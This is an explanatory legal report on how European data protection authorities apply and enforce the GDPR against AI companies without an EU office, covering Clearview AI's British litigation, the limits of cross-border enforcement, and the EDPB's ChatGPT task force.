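# How European data protection authorities enforce against AI providers with no EU establishment

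## The law and the authorities involved

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is the EU's main law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018. Every EU country has at least one independent data protection authority, which takes complaints, investigates, and can order a company to change its conduct or pay a fine. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they serve people in the EU or monitor what those people do there. Many AI companies fit that description without an office or employee in Europe. An authority acting against one of them often has a good legal case but few ways to make the company obey.

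AI companies come under data protection law because they copy web pages containing names and photographs to train their models, and because they store what users type into chatbots.

The GDPR replaced a 1995 EU data protection directive. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) describe the GDPR as a refinement of the directive with much heavier penalties. They argue that few companies complied with the directive because the fines were so small. When the French authority fined Facebook in 2017 for tracking users, the maximum was €150,000. The directive applied to a company with no EU presence if the company used equipment on EU territory, according to *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree common positions.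 The GDPR replaced this equipment test with one based on whom the company serves or monitors.

The GDPR may change soon. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the 2016 text applies until those talks produce a new law.

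### Personal data and controllers

Personal data, under Article 4, means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition has no exception for information that is already public, so a name on a web page counts, and so does a recognisable face in a holiday photo. Truly anonymous information is not personal data. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, sets out the test for whether someone is identifiable. An authority considers the means that the company or anybody else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The category can therefore grow without any change in the law. For example, a photograph of an unnamed passer-by is much easier to link to a name once a face search engine exists.

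Article 9 adds stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify a person. A company may not use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A company that scrapes the web (copies pages automatically, in bulk) to train its own model is the controller for that use, and so is a company that runs a chatbot for the public and keeps the conversations. When a hospital buys access to a model for its own purposes, the hospital is usually the controller and the AI company a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions and has fewer duties.

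Controllers need a legal basis for everything they do with personal data. Article 6 lists six, including the person's consent and the controller's "legitimate interests" where the person's rights do not outweigh them. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply. This matters for companies abroad, because one that refuses to answer an authority's questions has not shown that it complies.

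### Establishment and main establishment

A company has an establishment in the EU if it carries out real activity there through a stable presence. Whether it has a registered address there is not decisive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Weltimmo* (2015) that even minimal activity is enough if the company carries it out through stable arrangements. The threshold can be very low for companies that operate only online. The European Data Protection Board considers that a single employee or agent in the EU may be enough if that person works there with sufficient permanence.

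A company does not have an EU establishment merely because Europeans can open its website, because it hires a processor in the EU, or because it has appointed an EU representative. For example, a chatbot firm does not gain an establishment by renting servers from a cloud provider in Frankfurt. The representative is a contact point that Article 27 of the GDPR requires most foreign companies subject to the regulation to appoint, and it is often a law firm on a service contract.

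The GDPR covers any use of personal data "in the context of the activities" of a company's EU establishment, and authorities read this phrase widely. The EDPB gives the example of a Chinese online shop that handles all its data in China but has an office in Berlin for marketing to Europe. The office's work helps make the European sales profitable, and the EDPB considers that link close enough for the GDPR to cover the data on those sales. The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI company with a sales team in Dublin.

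Main establishment is a narrower concept than establishment. A company with offices in several EU countries needs one to use the one-stop-shop, where one national authority leads on its cross-border data use. The main establishment is the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how to use the data and has the power to get those decisions carried out, in which case that office is the main establishment.

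In 2023 the French authority asked the European Data Protection Board what happens when a company makes none of its decisions about the purposes and means of processing in the EU. *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) concludes that the company then has no main establishment and that the one-stop-shop should not apply. The company bears the burden of proof, and authorities may challenge what it tells them. The Board relied partly on the GDPR's drafting history. The Commission's first draft would have allowed a main establishment even where the company took no such decisions in the EU, but the legislators removed that passage.

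This is a practical problem for AI companies because the people who decide what goes into a training run usually work at headquarters. A company could open offices in Paris and Munich and still have no lead authority. The opinion does not cover companies with only one EU office, which Article 56 addresses in separate wording.

### Three positions a provider can be in

A provider with an EU establishment falls under Article 3(1), wherever its servers are and whether or not the people in the data live in Europe. It will often have a lead authority.

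Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers a provider with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The provider has all the same duties as an established one and must also appoint a representative. It does not benefit from the one-stop-shop, so each national authority can act for its own territory and the company may face several investigations into the same conduct at once, although each authority has less leverage over it.

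The GDPR does not apply to a provider that has no relevant establishment in the EU, offers nothing to people there and monitors nobody there. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of an Australian news app open only to subscribers with an Australian phone number. The company does not become subject to the GDPR when a subscriber checks the app on holiday in Germany. The Board also says that having data on someone in the EU is not enough to make the GDPR apply. So a model developer that offered no service in the EU could have the names of thousands of people there in its training data and remain outside the GDPR, unless its use of them amounted to monitoring.

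Whether the GDPR applies depends on the particular use of data, so the same American company can be subject to it for its chatbot users in Spain but not for its payroll in Texas.

### Powers and fines

Article 58 gives every authority the same set of powers. To investigate, an authority can carry out audits, order a company or its representative to hand over information, and demand access to data, equipment and premises. If it finds a problem, it can issue a warning or a reprimand, order the company to bring its data use into line by a deadline, order it to erase data, or stop transfers of data to a country outside the EU. It can also ban a use of data, temporarily or permanently, and impose a fine in addition to or instead of any of these measures. The company can appeal to the courts of the authority's country.

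Article 83 sets two caps on fines, each a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher.

| Type of breach | Cap | Turnover of €50 million | Turnover of €5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational duties, such as security, record-keeping or appointing a representative | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €100 million |
| Basic principles, legal basis, people's rights, transfers abroad, disobeying an authority's order | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €200 million |

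For a company with a turnover of €50 million, 4% is €2 million, so the fixed sum of €20 million sets the maximum fine. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is 4%, or €200 million. The two methods give the same result at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €20 million, so a start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory be fined twice its annual revenue.

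Actual fines are usually far below the legal maximum. Authorities must keep each fine proportionate, and they weigh factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. If one set of linked operations breaks several rules, the total fine may not exceed the cap for the gravest breach. The turnover used to calculate a cap can include that of the company's parent and subsidiaries, because recital 150 adopts the concept of an undertaking from EU competition law, which can treat them as a single undertaking.

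### Where an authority's power stops

Under international law, states have a lot of freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but they can enforce those rules in another state only if that state agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Article 3(2) of the GDPR is a rule about conduct abroad. Article 58 gives data protection authorities enforcement powers, which each authority exercises on the territory of its own member state under Article 55.

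The Italian authority can inspect an office in Milan, with whatever court permission Italian law requires, but not one in San Francisco. It can fine a Californian company, but if the company has no money or property in Italy, a bailiff has nothing to seize there. Disobeying an order is itself a breach subject to the higher level of fines, which is a real threat to a company with European assets. If the company has none, the further fine would also go unpaid.

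In recital 116 of the GDPR, the EU's legislators acknowledged that authorities may be "unable to pursue complaints or conduct investigations" beyond their borders. Within the EU, authorities must help one another and normally reply to a request within a month. Article 50 requires the Commission and the authorities to develop cooperation with their counterparts outside the EU, but it does not oblige any foreign country to take part.

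Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU also recognises a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data only if an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, supports it. A Californian court could similarly refuse to enforce an Italian fine without such an agreement, and European officials would have weak grounds to object.

### The companies

Five companies account for most of the experience so far.

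- Clearview AI, from New York, sells a face search engine, mainly to police forces, that it built from photographs scraped off the web, and it had no EU office when European authorities opened their cases.
- OpenAI, from San Francisco, offers the chatbot ChatGPT and had no EU office when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, moved against it in March 2023.
- Luka, also from San Francisco, runs Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, and had no EU office when the Garante took up its case in February 2023.
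- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou in China, offers a chatbot and publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it had no EU office when its case began in January 2025.
- Character Technologies, from California, runs Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play fictional or real people, and it too had no EU office at the start.

Britain kept a near-identical law, the UK GDPR, after it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has fought Clearview through the British courts over wording that EU authorities also apply.

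### The steps of a case

An authority that takes on a company of this kind has to work through the following, more or less in this order.

1. It shows that the GDPR applies, which means proving that the company serves people in the EU or monitors them.
2. It checks whether the company has an EU establishment. If there is none, the authority can act for its own country and has to coordinate with any others that are doing the same.
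3. It sends questions to the company, or to its EU representative if it has appointed one, and sets a deadline.
4. It decides whether to stop the service, or the part of it that uses data about people in its country. In an urgent case it can do this before it has any answers.
5. It rules on whether the company broke the law and sets the fine.
6. It tries to collect the money.
7. If the company opens an EU office along the way, the authority has to work out whether it may finish the case or must pass it to a lead authority in another country.

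## Showing that EU data protection law applies to a company abroad

To act against a company with no EU office, an authority must show under Article 3(2) of the GDPR that the company's use of data is "related to" offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring what they do there. The EDPB looks at where the person is when the company makes the offer or does the monitoring, so nationality and residence make no difference. A Brazilian tourist in Lisbon therefore counts, but a Portuguese citizen at home in São Paulo does not.

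EU data protection law applies to a company abroad if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An authority can usually prove the first easily against a company that runs a public chatbot. A company that only scrapes the web has no customers in Europe, so the authority has to prove monitoring, and lawyers still disagree about what counts as monitoring.

### Offering goods or services

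The authority has to show that the company intends to serve people in the EU. Under recital 23 of the GDPR, it is not enough that people there can open the website or find an email address on it, or that the site is in the company's home language. An American site's use of English is therefore weak evidence, even though Ireland and Malta also use English. Letting customers order in Italian and pay in euros, or mentioning customers in the EU, is much stronger evidence.

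The EDPB takes further signs from *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), a ruling on consumer contracts. The Court of Justice had to decide when a trader with a website "directs" its business to another country, which may allow a consumer there to sue at home. The court's list included phone numbers with an international dialling code, a web address ending in something other than the trader's own country code, references to foreign customers, and spending to help people abroad find the site through search engines. Directing a business to a country is not quite the same test as offering services there, but the EDPB considers the list a useful guide. An authority normally relies on several of these signs together.

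In the Board's examples, EU data protection law covers a Turkish website that prints photo albums if it works in French, Dutch and German, charges euros and posts the albums to countries where those languages are spoken. The law does not cover a university in Zurich when it recruits for a master's degree open to anyone with good enough German and English, if it charges fees in Swiss francs and does not advertise in the EU. The law does cover the same university for a summer course that it advertises at German and Austrian universities.

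A consumer chatbot normally passes this test because the company lets people in the EU open accounts, sells them subscriptions in euros and puts its app in their national app stores. DeepSeek nevertheless told the Italian authority that the GDPR did not apply to it. A chatbot's ability to answer in Italian is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large language model can learn Italian from its training data even if the company never considered Italy. The language of the menus, price list and advertising is better evidence of the company's intentions.

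It is less clear whether the offer to users also brings the data of people who have never used the chatbot under EU law. Suppose a company trains its model on web pages that mention a dentist in Seville, who has no account, then sells the chatbot in Spain. An English appeal court considered a similar question in *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), where Walter Soriano, who lived in Britain, sued a Californian news site and its journalists over articles about him. The Upper Tribunal summarises the case in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main British ruling on Clearview. Lord Justice Warby took the view in *Soriano* that the people in the data need not be the people receiving the offer, as long as the company's use of the data is related to the offer, and on that reading the dentist is protected.

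A company could reply that Article 3(2)(a) refers to offering goods or services to "such data subjects", which could easily mean the same people whose data the company uses. Lord Justice Warby also had to decide only whether Soriano's claim was arguable, because Soriano was still seeking permission to serve it on defendants abroad. Still, his reading seems the better one for chatbots, since training makes the product possible.

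### Monitoring behaviour

If a company offers no goods or services to people in the EU, the authority has to show that the company monitors their behaviour there. Under recital 24, it checks whether the company tracks people on the internet, including the "potential subsequent use" of profiling. Profiling means evaluating a person by automated means, for instance to predict their health, interests, reliability or movements.

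The EDPB counts targeted advertising, location tracking, cookies, CCTV and health apps as possible monitoring. In one of its examples, an American company records its users' sleep, weight and heartbeat and sends them daily advice. A companion chatbot that remembers what its users confide and adapts to their moods would probably count for the same reason. An authority could then apply EU law to its provider both for offering a service to people in the EU and for monitoring them.

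It is less clear that scraping counts as monitoring. An authority does not have to prove that the company was aiming at Europe. But the EDPB interprets "monitoring" as implying a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data on someone's behaviour, and it does not treat all online data collection as monitoring. A developer that copies billions of pages to train a language model collects a lot of information about people's behaviour, such as a forum post about a divorce or the results of a local marathon. It can argue that it never looked for any particular person or sorted the pages by person.

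In *Soriano*, Lord Justice Warby found it arguable that the journalists had monitored Soriano by assembling, analysing and sorting what they found online to write about him. He rejected the argument that publishing articles about someone is itself monitoring, and thought that merely collecting data on Soriano's behaviour might not be enough either. Clearview falls somewhere between the journalists and the developer of a language model. It organises its pictures by face so that a customer can find a particular person, but its staff do not study what those people do.

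EU courts have given little guidance on what monitoring means. The Upper Tribunal's review of the cases on territorial scope includes only one EU judgment, *Google v CNIL* (2019), which was about removing links from search results, and Google had an office in France. The British litigation is therefore the fullest judicial test of the question.

### The British case against Clearview

The ICO opened an investigation into Clearview in July 2020, together with Australia's privacy regulator. In May 2021 the campaign group Privacy International complained about Clearview to the British and French authorities, and other groups did the same in Italy, Greece and Austria, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. The ICO announced in November 2021 that it was considering fining Clearview just over £17 million. In notices dated 18 May 2022 it fined the company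 £7,552,800, then worth €9 million, and ordered it to stop collecting and using the data of UK residents and to delete what it had. The ICO found, among other breaches, that Clearview had no legal basis for using the data and had not told people about it.

Clearview's crawlers copy pictures from public web pages, along with details such as the page address, any caption and the social media profile name. The company discards pictures without faces. Its software turns each face in the rest into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and stores similar vectors close together. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system returns up to 120 similar pictures with links to their source pages, and the customer decides whether they show the same person. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by about 75 million a day. By March 2026 Clearview put the figure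 at over 60 billion, according to *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords.

Clearview had no British office. British clients ran 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020, but by the time of the fine all its customers were abroad, in countries such as the United States, Panama, Brazil and Mexico. The ICO therefore argued that the law applied because the service involved monitoring people in the UK. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions, and argued that British law did not cover it.

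The tribunal heard that question first, in November 2022, and ruled against the ICO in October 2023. The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, where three judges overturned the ruling on 6 October 2025. Although they reached opposite results, the two tribunals agreed on some points.

| Question | First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | Upper Tribunal, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do Clearview's customers monitor people's behaviour? | Yes | Yes |
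| Does Clearview itself monitor it? | No | Yes |
| Is Clearview's work "related to" its customers' monitoring? | Yes | Yes |
| Does working for foreign police and security agencies put Clearview outside the law? | Yes | No |
| Could the ICO act? | No | Yes |

Both tribunals had to interpret the EU's GDPR as well as the British version, because some of the conduct took place before 31 December 2020, when the EU regulation stopped applying directly in Britain. The judges found no difference between the two texts that affected the case.

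The First-tier Tribunal also had to decide what counts as behaviour, which the GDPR does not define. Its test was that a description of behaviour contains a verb. Someone's height, hair colour or name is not behaviour, but where they are, what they are doing and whom they are with all count. The example search results in evidence revealed people's relationships, jobs, smoking and drinking habits, and in some cases an arrest. The tribunal thought that identifying a person would not be monitoring by itself, but held that a single search could be, because police use the results to find out where a suspect was or to predict where they will be.

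The tribunal concluded that Clearview's database was so large that it must include people in Britain, and that each search would compare the customer's photograph with their faces too. Their presence could otherwise have been difficult to prove, since by Clearview's estimate only about 2% of its images carried location data. The tribunal's reasoning would help an authority against almost any company that scrapes the web on a large scale.

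### Whether Clearview itself has to do the monitoring

Clearview argued that Article 3(2)(b) applies only to a company that does the monitoring itself, and that it neither controlled nor knew what a police force did with the search results. For its reading of the article, it relied on European Commission papers from 2012 and 2016, in which the Commission described the new law as covering foreign companies that offer goods and services or monitor people's behaviour. It also argued that judges should read any law with effects abroad narrowly, out of respect for other states and because such a law is often futile against someone with no presence in the country.

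The ICO argued mainly from the text of the article, which refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour without specifying who has to do it. The First-tier Tribunal agreed, adding that if the article covered only the company doing the monitoring, two firms could split the work and the one collecting the data would escape the law. The Tribunal found the connection between Clearview's data processing and its customers' monitoring very close, because Clearview built the database only for its customers to search.

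The EDPB's guidelines give some support to each side. The Board considers that a cloud company storing data for a foreign health app is covered because the storage is related to the app's monitoring, so "related to" covers more than the monitoring itself. But that cloud company is a processor that follows the app company's instructions, whereas Clearview decides for itself what to collect. The guidelines do not settle whether one independent company can be covered because of another's monitoring, but the Upper Tribunal decided that it can.

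The ICO also argued that Clearview does monitor people. The First-tier Tribunal had rejected this argument because, it said, turning faces into numbers and grouping similar ones is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about what anybody did. One of the ICO's barristers, Jamie Susskind, responded by comparing Clearview's system to a video camera in a hotel lobby. He argued that most people would say the camera monitors the lobby even if nobody is watching, because the recording is there if someone needs it. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Upper Tribunal used the analogy in its decision.

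The judges relied heavily on recital 24, which refers to potential later use. They held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be monitoring, even if no human is watching, when the purpose is that somebody, including another company, may later use the data for profiling. They also gave weight to the kind of data involved, which they called "behaviourally rich". According to Ashfords, Clearview gathers pictures of the same person from different times and places, which may show them drinking, smoking, holding money or at a sports event.

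Clearview also argued that it would be disproportionate to apply the whole of the GDPR to a company because of trivial activity. The judges replied that Article 3(2)(b) has no minimum threshold, and that proportionality matters later, when a tribunal reviews the fine and the order.

How far this applies to other AI companies depends on why they collect the data. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks that other kinds of AI training on scraped data may now count as monitoring. That seems right for a company that scrapes social media to score job applicants, but it is less clear for a language model. A lobby camera records people so that someone can look up what a particular person did, and a developer does not normally keep training data for that purpose. The authority would have a stronger case if people used the finished model to ask about named private individuals and the company had designed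 it for that use.

### Whether serving foreign police puts a company outside the law

Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR excludes data use "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". National security is the standard example. All sides accepted that the ICO could not regulate a foreign police force, but they disagreed about whether it could regulate the force's private supplier.

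The First-tier Tribunal thought that Clearview's own work was part of an activity outside EU law, because all of its customers used the service for law enforcement or national security. After the ruling, the ICO stressed that this exemption was narrow. In a statement that Slaughter and May quote, it maintained that it could still act against other companies abroad that use data about people in Britain.

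On appeal, Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, expanded on this argument, saying that when a police force uploads a photograph, its work and Clearview's are "two sides of the same coin". If the ICO regulated Clearview's work, she said, it would be regulating a foreign state "by the back door". She argued that the exclusion must have been meant to prevent this, because the EU already had no power over foreign states or its members' national security, and lawmakers do not write provisions with no effect.

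The ICO and Privacy International, which had joined the case to support the ICO, interpreted the exclusion differently. The ICO argued that it covers the activities of foreign states as well as matters that EU countries have kept for themselves. Privacy International argued that it concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its members, and that international law protects foreign states separately. Under both interpretations, foreign states are exempt from data protection law, and a private company is exempt only if it shares a state's immunity.

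The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The Court of Justice has repeatedly interpreted the exclusion narrowly. In *Schrems II* (2020), it held that Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States remained subject to the GDPR even though American security agencies might then read the data. In a 2021 Latvian case, it refused to apply the exclusion to a public register of drivers' penalty points, although road safety is a typical task of the state.

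The judges also found it hard to see how Clearview's work merged with its customers'. The customer uploads a picture, Clearview searches its own database, and the customer decides what to do with the results. These are separate steps, and the same could be said of any transaction in which two parties exchange data. Clearview had also scraped and indexed billions of pictures before any customer uploaded one.

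The remaining issue was immunity. English courts extend a state's immunity to its servants and agents. In 2007, for example, the Court of Appeal protected a Canadian bank that was holding gold for Mongolia's central bank, because it was acting as the central bank's agent. Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, and it emphasised its independence when it argued that it had nothing to do with its customers' monitoring. Closer ties to the police would strengthen its claim to a state's protection, but would also make it harder to deny that its work is related to theirs.

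The ICO reported in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that it had won on three of its four grounds of appeal. It lost on the fourth, which concerned the trial with British clients in 2019 and 2020. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, and told it to proceed on the basis that the ICO had the power to act.

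### The Court of Appeal, and what counts in the EU

On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal. The court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview's conduct was unlawful. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview again argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and warned that a deletion order could end its business.

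*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three grounds of appeal, based on Privacy International's written argument: (1) whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, (2) whether it is enough that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and (3) whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International, which supports the ICO, argues that the third ground matters only if Clearview wins the first, because Clearview claims no immunity for its own monitoring. If that is right, Clearview has to win the first ground and at least one of the others.

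If the ICO wins because the court agrees that passive collection can be monitoring, the UK GDPR could apply to many more firms that scrape personal data. If the ICO wins only because of what Clearview's customers do, the ruling will mainly affect firms that sell searchable data to people who investigate others. A developer whose customers use a model to write emails would then face much less risk.

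The Upper Tribunal's ruling binds the First-tier Tribunal, and a Court of Appeal judgment would bind both tribunals, but British courts have no authority over EU regulators such as the French and Italian ones. Those regulators have to follow the Court of Justice and the courts of their own country. The EDPB's guidelines are not legally binding, but regulators usually follow the guidelines because they wrote them together.

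EU courts could still find the British rulings persuasive, because the judges relied mostly on the EU's recitals and on Court of Justice judgments, which any EU court could also use. An authority defending a decision against a scraping company could use the arguments about the hotel camera or outsourcing. It would be wise to wait for the Court of Appeal to rule before relying heavily on the British rulings.

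The French, Italian and Greek authorities had all fined Clearview by the end of 2022, without needing the British ruling, and they treated the GDPR as applying to the company. If a company challenges such a decision in an EU country, the national court can ask the Court of Justice what "monitoring" means, and the answer would bind every authority in the EU.

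## Which authority acts, and how they coordinate

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority to run the case against it. The EDPB concludes in its *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023) that such a company has to deal with the authority in every country where it is active.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also apply the GDPR as members of the European Economic Area (EEA), so the provider of a chatbot available throughout the area could face cases in 30 countries at once. There are more than 30 authorities, because Germany divides the supervision of private companies among its regions.

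No national data protection authority can decide for the others, because Article 55 of the GDPR limits each one to its own country. If the Belgian authority bans a chatbot, the ban applies only in Belgium, and the Danish authority can still find the same chatbot lawful. Both decisions can stand until a national court refers the point to the Court of Justice.

The GDPR's procedure for shared cases, in which other authorities comment on a lead authority's draft decision, applies only to "cross-border processing". Article 4(23) defines this as data use connected with a company's offices in more than one EU country, or with a single EU office if it substantially affects people in more than one country. A dating app run from Lyon probably meets the second definition once it has many users in Belgium. Both definitions require an office in the EU, so a Californian chatbot provider with users in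 all 30 EEA countries but no European office does no cross-border processing in the legal sense.

In 2022 the Board proposed that a company with no EU establishment should report a data breach to the authority of every country where affected people live, according to JD Supra's *EDPB's October plenary* (2022). Previously, notifying the authority in the representative's country was enough. The Board adopted the change in March 2023, so a foreign chatbot company that leaks its users' conversations may have to notify regulators in 30 countries, normally within 72 hours.

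No rule determines which authority should act first. People can complain to the authority where they live or work, or where the breach took place, and that authority has to handle the complaint itself because there is no lead authority to pass it to. Beyond that, each authority decides how much staff time to spend on a company abroad.

### The binding dispute procedure

Article 65 allows the EDPB to settle certain disputes between authorities with a binding decision, usually when other authorities object to a lead authority's draft. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) lists one such dispute, over the French authority's draft decision on the hotel group Accor. The EDPB can also decide which authority is responsible for a company's main establishment. Neither kind of dispute can arise over a company with no EU office, because it has no lead authority or main establishment.

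Any authority can ask the Board for an opinion on a question that affects several countries. If another authority then departs from the opinion, Article 65 also allows the Board to issue a binding decision, and this part of the article does not mention establishments. In theory, the authorities could use this procedure to impose a single answer on, say, whether a developer may scrape personal data for training without consent.

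This route would be awkward because the Board takes the position in Guidelines 8/2022 that the GDPR's cooperation and consistency mechanisms apply only to companies established in the EEA, and Article 65 is part of the consistency mechanism. An opinion would also answer a general question of law, so each authority would still have to establish for itself what a company like DeepSeek had done.

### What authorities can require of one another

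Under Article 61, an authority can ask another for information, or ask it to carry out an inspection or investigation. The other authority may refuse only if it lacks the power to do what was asked or if doing it would be illegal. If it does not reply within a month, the requesting authority can take a temporary measure in its own country and bring the matter to the Board. The wording of Article 61 does not exclude cases against companies without an EU establishment, although the Board's position on such companies, read literally, would rule out this tool too.

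Mutual assistance is useful if a foreign company has a representative, documents or staff in another EU country. For example, the Spanish authority could ask the Irish authority to get documents from the company's representative in Dublin. Mutual assistance does not help with documents or staff outside the EU.

Article 62 allows joint operations, in which staff from several authorities investigate together and the host authority can give visiting staff its powers. Authorities have a right to take part if the conduct is likely to substantially affect a significant number of people in their countries, even if the company has no office in the EU. But the lead authority has the duty to invite them, so when there is no lead authority, a joint operation depends on the authorities' willingness to cooperate.

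Small authorities may need technical help more than visiting inspectors. The Board keeps a list of outside specialists, the Support Pool of Experts, to provide it. At the Board's March 2025 meeting, one member recalled that the pool was originally meant to support investigations and enforcement (EDPB, 2025). Experts can test a chatbot from anywhere, so this help does not depend on the company having a European office.

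In urgent, exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority bypass the shared procedure and take a temporary measure in its own country for up to three months. When a company has no lead authority, there is no shared procedure to bypass, so an authority does not need this exception. It can use its ordinary powers under Article 58, without the three-month limit. In March 2023, the Garante relied on Article 58 to order OpenAI to stop using Italian users' data.

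Article 66 also lets any authority ask the Board for an urgent binding decision when a competent authority has failed to act, and the Board has two weeks to decide. Norway used the urgency procedure in 2023 against Meta, whose lead authority is the Irish DPC. The Board instructed the DPC to ban some of Meta's targeted advertising throughout the EEA.

That worked because one authority could give an order for the whole area. Against a provider with no EU office, the Board would have to instruct each inactive authority separately. The wording of Article 66 may allow this, but a national regulator would have to accuse most of the others of neglecting their duties.

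### The ChatGPT task force

The remaining option is voluntary coordination, and the largest attempt concerned ChatGPT. After the Garante's order, the Spanish authority asked the Board to discuss the matter, as Sterling reported for Reuters in April 2023. Regulators from 29 countries attended the Board's online meeting on 13 April. According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), they set up a task force to exchange information and "foster cooperation on possible enforcement actions". The Board's staff were to look for authorities interested in joining.

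Spain's data protection authority announced a preliminary investigation into OpenAI on the same day the European Data Protection Board launched its ChatGPT task force, according to Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force*.

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) sets out the more precise mandate that the Board gave the task force in January 2024. Members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI and their cases, coordinate their public statements, and "swiftly" identify issues that needed a common approach. The task force had no power to investigate OpenAI or give it orders.

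Its most practical product was a common questionnaire, which the authorities published as an annex to the report. Several of them sent it to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The questions covered the company's legal basis for using personal data, what it told people about that use, and security. The authorities could therefore compare answers to the same questions, and OpenAI did not have to answer a different set for each country. Each authority still had to assess the answers itself.

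The report, dated 23 May 2024, contains what the Board called preliminary views. The Irish law firm William Fry goes through them in detail in its summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*.

The task force looked separately at collecting training data (including by scraping) and cleaning it, training the model, handling users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and training on the prompts. OpenAI relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, which requires a company to show, among other things, that it needs the data for the interest it names.

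The task force thought safeguards could tip the balance between the company's interests and people's rights in the company's favour. It suggested setting precise collection criteria, excluding certain types of data and sources, such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before and after training. It accepted that nobody can check scraped data record by record, but it expected OpenAI to prove that its safeguards worked. It did not decide whether OpenAI had met the test, so the main legal question about ChatGPT's training stayed open.

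A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to inform that person. Article 14 makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the task force accepted that a company scraping the web might qualify. It allowed no such exception for prompts, so OpenAI has to tell users if it trains on what they type. OpenAI also cannot use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for personal data in their prompts.

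Controllers must keep personal data accurate. ChatGPT generates probable text, so it can make up details about a real person, and users may believe them. The task force wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be "biased or made up" (Global Relay, *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*). But it considered such warnings "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

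This was the report's toughest finding, and it applies to every developer whose model sometimes invents facts. The task force also noted that OpenAI encouraged people to request erasure when it could not correct an error for technical reasons. Erasure may not satisfy someone who wants ChatGPT to give the right date of birth.

### What the task force achieved

The task force did much of what the Board had asked. It drew up common questions, identified the main issues and reached some agreement on each. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the authorities told one another about their cases, because the Board removes details of ongoing investigations from its published minutes.

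It was slow, however. The report came out 13 months after the Board set up the task force and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had opened an Irish office three months before the report, which made the Irish DPC its lead authority for new cross-border cases. Most of the authorities were therefore already losing the chance to act on their own when they agreed on their first common views.

The views were also cautious. National investigations were still running, and the report presented its findings as a "common denominator" among the authorities, according to The Star's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). A text that every authority can accept will tend to leave out their disagreements, which are where coordination is most needed.

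The bigger problem was that the Board did not ask the task force to divide the investigation among its members or agree on a remedy. It could have asked the French authority to examine the training data and the Dutch one to test security, with every authority then relying on the results. The GDPR does not prevent this, although each authority would still have had to adopt its own decision.

The Board returned to the subject in February 2025, after the Garante ordered DeepSeek's companies to stop using Italian users' data. The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) record that other authorities were also looking into DeepSeek and that the campaign group NOYB had filed complaints about transfers of personal data to China. The members extended the task force's remit to AI enforcement in general and made it their forum for coordinating on DeepSeek.

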